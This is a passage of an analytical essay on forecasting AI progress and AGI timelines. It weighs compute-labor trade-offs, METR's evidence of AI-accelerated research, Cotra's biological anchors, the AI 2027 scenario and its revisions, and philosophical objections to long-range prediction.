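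Human research effort at the leading labs will therefore almost certainly grow more slowly in the 2030s than it does now. Unless something else makes up for this, algorithmic progress should slow too.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Computers could make up for a shortage of researchers by running more experiments or by doing the researchers' work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how well compute and labor substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on the version of the model used, and the data can't show which version is right. Compute and labor are good substitutes in one version, but in another, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the leading models, more of one helps little without more of the other.

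Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes a position between these, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With compute fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast. To double the speed, a lab needs either 3.5 times as much labor or twice as much labor and compute. Under this formula, a shortage of chips never stops progress completely, but each added researcher contributes less if compute doesn't grow too.

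The historical evidence is mixed. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that people had many of the founding ideas of AI by the 1960s but lacked the computers to use them. But Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 language-model innovations, and found that about half could have been developed with no more than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. For the innovations that took substantial resources, the amount needed doubled each year.

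### How much of the research AI already does

The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

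Tadepalli thinks that share is too high. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to also give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train its final models. If research labor and research compute both doubled, progress would double too by his formula, but labor would account for only 55% of the change. He puts AI's share below 50%. He is probably right that extra experiments account for some of the progress, but the exact share depends on a formula that nobody has tested well.

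AI seems to be helping elsewhere too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This shows that they are producing more code, but not that they are having better ideas. The difficulty of dividing up research may also limit the gains from more AI labor. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers would have to split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

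Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as before and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met this threshold.

The strongest challenge to this is Nostalgebraist's observation that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about the same amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's later acceleration might therefore also have come mostly from reasoning training. If so, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should hold steady at its new rate, as OpenAI's did, but if AI assistance was the main cause, progress should keep getting faster as the assistants improve.

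## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

To predict when AGI or some other milestone will arrive, forecasters need both the trends in compute and algorithms and an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone will require. Models that combine the two have produced dates from early 2027 to the 2050s. The newest models also include AI helping to build better AI, a feedback loop that may have begun at Anthropic.

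### How a gap becomes a date

The forecaster estimates the effective compute a milestone needs, projects how much will be available each year, and finds the year when supply overtakes the requirement. If the requirement is G orders of magnitude above today's supply, and the supply grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the wait is

G / g years.

Suppose the gap is six orders of magnitude. Growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold, closes it in 6.7 years, while growth of 0.4, or 2.5-fold, takes 15 years. If the estimated requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by 3.3 years at the faster rate and 7.5 at the slower one. In this example, using the wrong growth rate moves the date more, by 8.3 years.

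Nobody knows the requirement, so most models spread probability over a wide range of possible values. The chance that the milestone is feasible by a given year is the probability that the requirement is below that year's supply. This table uses a bell curve centered on a gap of six orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three.

| Growth in orders of magnitude per year | 16% chance | 50% chance | 84% chance |
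|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 7.5 years | 15 years | 22.5 years |

Moravec's hardware forecasts worked similarly, but he estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas these models estimate the far larger amount of computation needed to train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known model of this kind. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods.

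| Anchor | Compute needed for training |
|---|---|
| Neural network (three versions, with short, medium or long waits for feedback) | Enough to train a network that runs on about as much compute as the brain |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Lifetime | As much as a brain uses while a person grows up |
| Evolution | As much as animals' nervous systems used over evolutionary history |

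She gave the most weight to the neural network anchors. Her central estimate was that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. If it resembled the largest networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take

F × H × K × Pᵅ

operations. F is the number of operations per second and P the number of parameters. K and α describe how much more data larger models need. H, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how many seconds of experience a model needs to find out whether it did something well. (METR's task time horizon measures what finished systems can do, so the two are different.)

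Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the time a model must wait for feedback on what it does. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so H could change the computation needed for training by a factor of more than 10 million. Her median estimate was about 10³¹ operations for short waits and 10³⁸ for long ones. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, 10³¹ operations is equivalent to about 30 million years of experience.

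Cotra also lowered the probability that very little training compute would be enough, since companies would soon have tested such small amounts, and left a 10% chance that all the anchors were too low. The lifetime anchor supports the first adjustment. By Erdil's figures, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many, but the model was not transformative in Cotra's sense.

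To estimate the supply of compute, she projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model gave about a 46% chance that the required compute would be attainable by 2050, and that her overall median for transformative AI was also 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to start the transformation, and programming gives much faster feedback than most jobs.

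### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

Cotra's dates are still in the future, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks her growth rates using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, as compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold.

Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of her error. Her main evidence was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly. But algorithms for the leading AI models improved faster than those in the study. She had warned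 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

The error matters a great deal because her gap was about 12 orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to close at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year but 12 years at 10.7-fold. Her median was later than the 22-year figure suggests because she expected spending growth to slow. Crox's numbers also bring forward the median of a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, from 2043 to 2030.

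Her strange-looking anchors had less effect on the forecast. Keeping only the version with a brain-sized network and feedback after hours or days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. This balance may have come from good judgment or luck.

The model's forecast was also overconfident. It put the chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect at less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model used single values for important growth rates where it should have used ranges. Even now, Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress is so wide that, if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude could take anywhere from less than three years to seven.

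### What Davidson inferred from past failures

Davidson tried in 2021 to forecast AGI without estimating how much compute it needs. His method, which he called semi-informative priors, considers only how much people have tried so far without success. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (n + 1/f),

where f is the chance one would have given the very first trial. Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet. Davidson thought this far too high for AGI and used about 1/300 when counting each year since 1956 as a trial.

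By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.3%. The chance over the ten years from 2027 through 2036 is 2.6%. That ten-year chance rises to 5.6% if f is 1/100 and falls to 0.9% if f is 1/1,000.

A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total research or compute devoted to AI so far. Both have grown quickly, so a decade now contains many more trials than it used to. Davidson combined several versions and arrived at a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

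The formula counts a machine that completes a week's programming as a failure to reach AGI, just like the checkers program of 1957. Its result is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but a poor final forecast. Still, it shows that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI in the next decade, particularly when investment is growing fast.

### Feedback from automated research

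Neither of these methods allows for AI speeding up its own development. In the six-order example, the first order of magnitude takes 1.1 years at the faster rate. If each order of magnitude gained makes research 25% faster, the gap closes in 4.1 years instead of 6.7. If each one takes 25% longer than the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas, closing the gap takes 12.5 years.

Both effects are real, and nobody knows which is stronger. Davidson's 2023 model added feedback to Cotra's framework, which moved the median arrival date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

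Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it caused the doubled pace that METR found there. In that case, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that their labor is now about ten times as productive.

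Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts speedups as large as the 12-fold one that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments than lose its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3-fold.

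OpenAI's comparison was with an older AI model, so AI's total contribution is probably larger. But Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. The feedback is probably real, but its size is much less certain than a single figure such as tenfold suggests.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

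The AI 2027 scenario made this feedback famous. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

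The scenario was meant as one plausible future. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, in 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028.

One of the model's methods extended METR's time horizon trend until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, n doublings take

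10 × d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take 44 months and 30 take 48. The last ten take four months, compared with 50 if every doubling took five months. The accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 50 months, however short the horizon was at the start.

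The blogger titotal criticized this curve in June 2025. The authors had given little justification for assuming it, even though it affected the result so much that the starting horizon hardly mattered. The curve also fitted METR's earlier data poorly. If the doubling time is five months today, the curve implies it was 14 months ten doublings ago, but METR had found a fairly steady seven months.

There was a reason to expect some acceleration. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. But this doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that the doublings have already started to shorten. The argument supports including an accelerating curve among the possibilities, with much less confidence about when the acceleration begins.

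The authors replied that the critique didn't overturn their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said it wouldn't change their overall median much, but later added that it plausibly would. They apologized for updating the model without announcing it, and challenged critics to produce something better. In December 2025 they replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly, they said, because they now expected less speedup from AI before that point.

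### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model combines projections of compute and research labor with the effect of AI on research, including AI's skill at choosing experiments. At first, the model used only METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs. It was unclear what time horizon would be enough, so an update in August 2026 added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

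Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the programming method with a simple version. Let u be the speedup, so that u − 1 is the gain from AI. If the gain doubles every d months, the wait until the speedup reaches a required level U is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. Reaching that speedup would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the current speedup is hard to measure. If it were fourfold, as Anthropic's staff had estimated in a survey, the date would be about September 2027. If it were 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be April 2030.

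The revenue method assumes that an AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because the methods use the same compute projections and the same people chose the inputs. Those people acknowledge that they may have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

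The authors' final forecasts for an automated coder were still far apart in August.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The early dates are fairly close together, but the late ones differ by 40 years. The authors built the model together, so most of that gap must come from the inputs they chose and their adjustments for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland, for example, moved his dates later because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

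### How events have compared with AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events had moved at 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The figure depended on how they averaged, since the median individual prediction was at 84%. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, after updating the data and dropping some older predictions. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

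The predictions differ widely in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. Revenue at the leading AI companies has overtaken the scenario's prediction. The first grading put the speedup of AI research, which drives the scenario's rapid progress in 2027, at only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario also had China's government consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths in the scenario are more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work.

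Three months after the August estimate, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They read METR's findings at Anthropic as implying that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their conclusion doesn't imply that capabilities as a whole were five months ahead, but it does show how poorly the speedup, the scenario's most important quantity, had been measured.

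### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo's dates moved later after he began writing AI 2027, then much earlier in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

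The last row is the most striking because a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire research staff, is harder to build than an automated coder.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change partly to METR's data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the revision.

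The November change came mostly from METR's report on Anthropic. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by then. The authors tried several simple extrapolations, and most gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also looked at only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median date of February 2027.

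This last date deserves little weight. If fewer than 4% of the simulations match what happened, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect the simulations that do match. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. The evidence that few simulations matched is also uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Applying METR's 80% share for AI to the 1.4-fold estimate, which includes other companies' models, gives a speedup of only about 1.3-fold.

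Tadepalli also objects that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, not whether automated researchers could quickly build AI that beats experts at everything else. The authors gave that a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Progress in other fields may need data that AI can't collect inside a computer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

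### What frequent revision shows

Someone who expects AGI in 2030 should move the date when better evidence arrives, and evidence about AI arrives every month, so frequent revisions aren't a sign of bad forecasting. But good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If Lifland had expected in April that he would choose an earlier date when he revised his forecast in August, he should have chosen that date immediately.

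All three revisions in 2026 moved the team's dates earlier. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and the team had previously moved its dates later. Todd found that many other forecasters also underestimated recent progress, so the team and these forecasters may all have reacted too slowly to the same evidence.

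Lifland's median moved by about two years between January and August, which is small for someone whose 80% range in August was 43 years wide. The November change was much larger. His August forecast implies that he gave an automated coder less than about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and a superhuman researcher, the harder milestone, must have been less likely still. In November he put the chance of a superhuman researcher by then above 50%. This is reasonable only if he thought the new evidence was at least four times as likely in a world where the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't. METR's report might be that strong, but outsiders can't tell from the redacted version.

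The revisions are probably mostly sound updates about the next two or three years, but they also show how little the models could predict about later years. Cotra's median moved by ten years in the space of two years, and correcting a few growth rates moves Davidson's by 13 years. When one uncertain input can move a date that far, a median of 2045 is little better than a guess that the milestone will come sometime in the middle of the century.

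Even at shorter lead times, the forecasters should become more certain as data comes in. The AI Futures Project expects this too, but notes that a delay could make its authors less certain. If the automated coder doesn't arrive soon, more of the probability moves to years when compute grows more slowly, which spreads out the possible dates. Unless a deliberate slowdown intervenes, readers can judge the November forecast at the end of 2027 by whether the superhuman AI researcher has arrived.

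## Arguments that distant AI progress cannot be predicted

Forecasting models use past progress in AI to predict future progress. Some critics reject this approach on principle, arguing that nobody can foresee new knowledge, that publishing a forecast changes what happens, or that nothing in the past resembles AGI closely enough to learn from.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He was attacking theories such as Marxism, which claim to have found laws of historical development. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the argument in three steps:

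1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Premise 1 holds for AI, where much of the progress comes from new methods. Popper supports premise 2 by arguing that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. For example, a researcher who could have described the Transformer in detail in 2010 would have invented it seven years before it was published.

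Popper also thought that trends were no substitute for laws, because a trend, unlike a law of nature, can stop when the conditions behind it change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he believed that long-range predictions work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent." Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system fits this description, but modern society does not fit it.

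The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, took up the argument in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcast host Joe Walker. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900, he said, would have left out nuclear power, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity could produce energy. Even a forecaster who had magically learned about nuclear power wouldn't have foreseen the environmental movement's opposition to it, and might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming.

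Zender quotes Deutsch as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. In a talk summarized by Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign it was imminent. He also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, benchmark trends would not help predict when AGI will arrive. But his claim that AGI is inevitable seems to contradict his own rule, since building it would take new knowledge.

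*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario extrapolates the creation of knowledge from current trends, which the post says Popper showed to be impossible.

### Predictable rates and first-time events

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because, as Mises Wire points out, it is true by definition if "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet. A professor could tell his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That wouldn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. Unforeseen discoveries will surely come, but we have reason to expect them from past experience rather than from logic.

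People can also predict that something will exist without knowing how to make it, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. Most AGI forecasts do this, giving a date for a capability without specifying the method.

A forecaster also doesn't need to know about individual inventions to predict their combined effect. In 1965, Moore didn't know how engineers would fit a thousand times as many components on a chip, yet his ten-year forecast was only a factor of two too high. Hindcasts of technology costs have also given a good idea of how large forecast errors will be. New knowledge strongly affected those costs, so Deutsch seems to be wrong that nobody can give probabilities in such cases.

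He does accept predictions that follow from a good explanation. He told Walker he admired a book from around 1970 that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, because the book explained why the system couldn't last. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By that standard, a forecast based on a good explanation of why more compute makes AI more capable could also be legitimate.

Cost trends are fairly predictable because they combine many small inventions, and those that come early offset those that come late. A first-time event may depend on a single invention. Suppose AGI needs one breakthrough, which is equally likely to come in any year and takes 20 years on average. If it instead needed ten smaller advances, one after another, each taking two years on average, the average wait would also be 20 years, but the arrival date would be easier to predict.

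| What AGI still needs | Average wait | Range that covers 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 20 years | 1 to 60 years |
| Ten smaller advances | 20 years | 11 to 31 years |

In both cases the forecaster knows the rate of discovery exactly, but the range for the single breakthrough is almost useless for planning. A real forecaster also doesn't know how many advances are missing. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that already beats people in 80% of fields. Nobody could tell from that figure how long AGI would take, because the remaining fields might be easy or extremely hard.

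The reply to Popper works well for a first-time event that is a known point on a measured scale, such as the first chip with a billion transistors. It works much less well for AGI, because nobody knows what point on any scale would be enough, and not at all for inventions that nobody has thought of.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says he thinks nobody can yet reason usefully about a world in which AI runs whole companies. People in the 1760s could have tried to prepare for an industrial world, he says, but they couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. Cotra replies that she is asking about something nearer, namely where AI would first have explosive consequences, which could be inside the AI companies.

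Narayanan agreed that some evidence would substantially change his views, such as AI companies letting their systems lead teams and handle large sums of money. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a step in that direction, though assisting with research is still far from running a company.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Another argument is that publishing a forecast could make it wrong, even if it would have been right had it stayed secret. Investors, researchers and governments act on forecasts, and their actions affect how fast AI improves.

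Forecasts can speed up AI progress or slow it down. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract money and talent, which speeds up progress, but also to make regulation seem urgent. Warnings can have the opposite of their intended effect. Sempere cites a 2023 post by Sam Altman about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent many years warning about the dangers of AGI. Altman thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funded and getting people interested in the subject. The post may have been meant to hurt, but if it is even partly right, few people would have predicted that Yudkowsky's warnings would have this effect.

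Regulation could have a larger effect. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development in the United States and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Forecasters who extend today's trends to 2035 assume that no such law will pass.

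The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can still be correct. They wrote about quantities such as prices, but the reasoning also works for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that AGI will arrive by 2040, and R(p) is the true probability after everyone has reacted. The forecast is correct if

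R(p) = p.

For example, suppose the true chance is 60% if the published forecast is zero, and each additional 10 points in the forecast prompts enough regulation to lower the chance by 5 points. Publishing 60% would reduce the true chance to 30%, but publishing 40% would reduce it to 40%, which matches the forecast.

A correct forecast like this always exists if R is continuous. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. The gap must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

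This result can fail when people react suddenly to a forecast. Suppose Congress will ban AGI research if the published chance of AGI reaches 50%, and the true chance is 70% without a ban and 10% with one. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Real politics is less abrupt, though. If the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%, a forecast of 47.5% is correct.

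Two other conditions are hard to meet for AI. The forecaster must be able to make a correct forecast in private, which is in doubt for AGI, and must know how people will react to the published forecast. There may also be more than one correct forecast. If investors will fund AGI only when its published chance is at least 40%, and its true chance is 60% with their money and 15% without it, then forecasts of 60% and 15% would both be correct. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling in this way, because companies invested to keep up with it.

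Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a public forecast need not defeat itself, but their result does little to help find an AI forecast that would stay correct once published. Over the next year or two, publishing a forecast probably has little effect on the outcome, because AI companies' spending depends more on customers and lenders than on any one forecast. Over 20 years, governments have much more time to react to a forecast.

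Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by making the forecast conditional on no new regulation, though Sempere points out that nobody can score the forecast if people do take action.

### Whether the past offers a fair comparison

The remaining argument concerns reference classes, the sets of similar past cases that forecasters use to estimate probabilities. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. In outline, the argument is:

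1. A trustworthy probability must come from similar past cases or from a reliable theory.
2. AGI has no similar past cases, and nobody has a reliable theory of how it will arrive.
3. Therefore any probability for AGI's arrival is a guess.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make a narrower version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and contrast them with estimates for asteroids, which scientists can base on records of thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics.

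In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) found that starting estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of reference class.

A good track record can't settle differences between forecasters' estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never says less than 1%. It would take a comparison of about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get a better Brier score. This is a serious problem for estimates of very unlikely disasters, but not for forecasts of whether AGI will arrive by 2040, because most forecasters put that probability far above 1%.

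Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that success in forecasting earlier milestones is evidence of skill in forecasting later ones. They worry more about what the milestones mean. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought revealed little about AI's effects on the world.

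*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends giving probabilities even when there is no clear reference class. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, points to its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still writing that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on February 24. This is a good example of how changing probabilities can help people, but it is much weaker support for a forecast about 2045, because troop movements gave the Ukraine forecasters new evidence every week.

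The reference-class argument is more convincing when it concerns a change of technical approach. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" on which each rung is a more flexible way of computing than the one below. If AGI needs another rung, progress on the current one may be of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answers that the next approach could come soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If a is the number of years since the last big advance, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is

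a / (a + t).

Large language models based on the Transformer were nine years old in 2026, and by Alexander's dating modern deep learning was 16. The formula gives these waits for an advance of the same size:

| Size of advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

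Alexander uses the early dates to show that needing a new approach is no reason to dismiss AGI in the next few years. He is right about that, but the same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. (He thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before.)

His other answer is that a new approach would probably take over where language models stop improving and continue at the same rate. But growth in training compute sped up when deep learning took off, and growth in capabilities sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. In both cases, forecasts that extrapolated the old rate would soon have been far too low. A new approach could instead take years to catch up with the old one, so forecasters who think AGI will need one should give wider ranges than the current trend suggests.

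### Planning when the probabilities are weak

Planners can sometimes make a good decision without an accurate probability estimate. Suppose preparing for AGI by 2030 costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrives by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, so people who put it at 10% and 60% can agree to do it. If preparing would prevent only $3 billion of harm, the chance has to be above 33%, and the same people would disagree about whether to prepare. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough.

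Some skeptics of long-range AI forecasting recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Some preparations, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems, would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI would change under different investment plans or international agreements. Telling an official only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help her decide whether a policy would make it less likely.

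Sarma and colleagues state that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of this advice, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The published text still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with amateurs, and it describes the survey question on full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, when the question was only about feasibility. People make such mistakes too, and these two don't affect the advice on planning.

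Sempere warns that scenario planning may assume even more strongly than forecasting that people know roughly what is coming, and may give them no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's answer to an unpredictable future was to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that people can see and correct the unintended effects.

Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest deciding in advance what evidence would make planners reconsider plans that assume AGI is far off. Their triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger may be close. If the recent doubling time holds, AI would go from one-week tasks to four-week tasks on METR's measure by around the middle of 2027. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so planners would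 still need to judge whether AI had met the condition.

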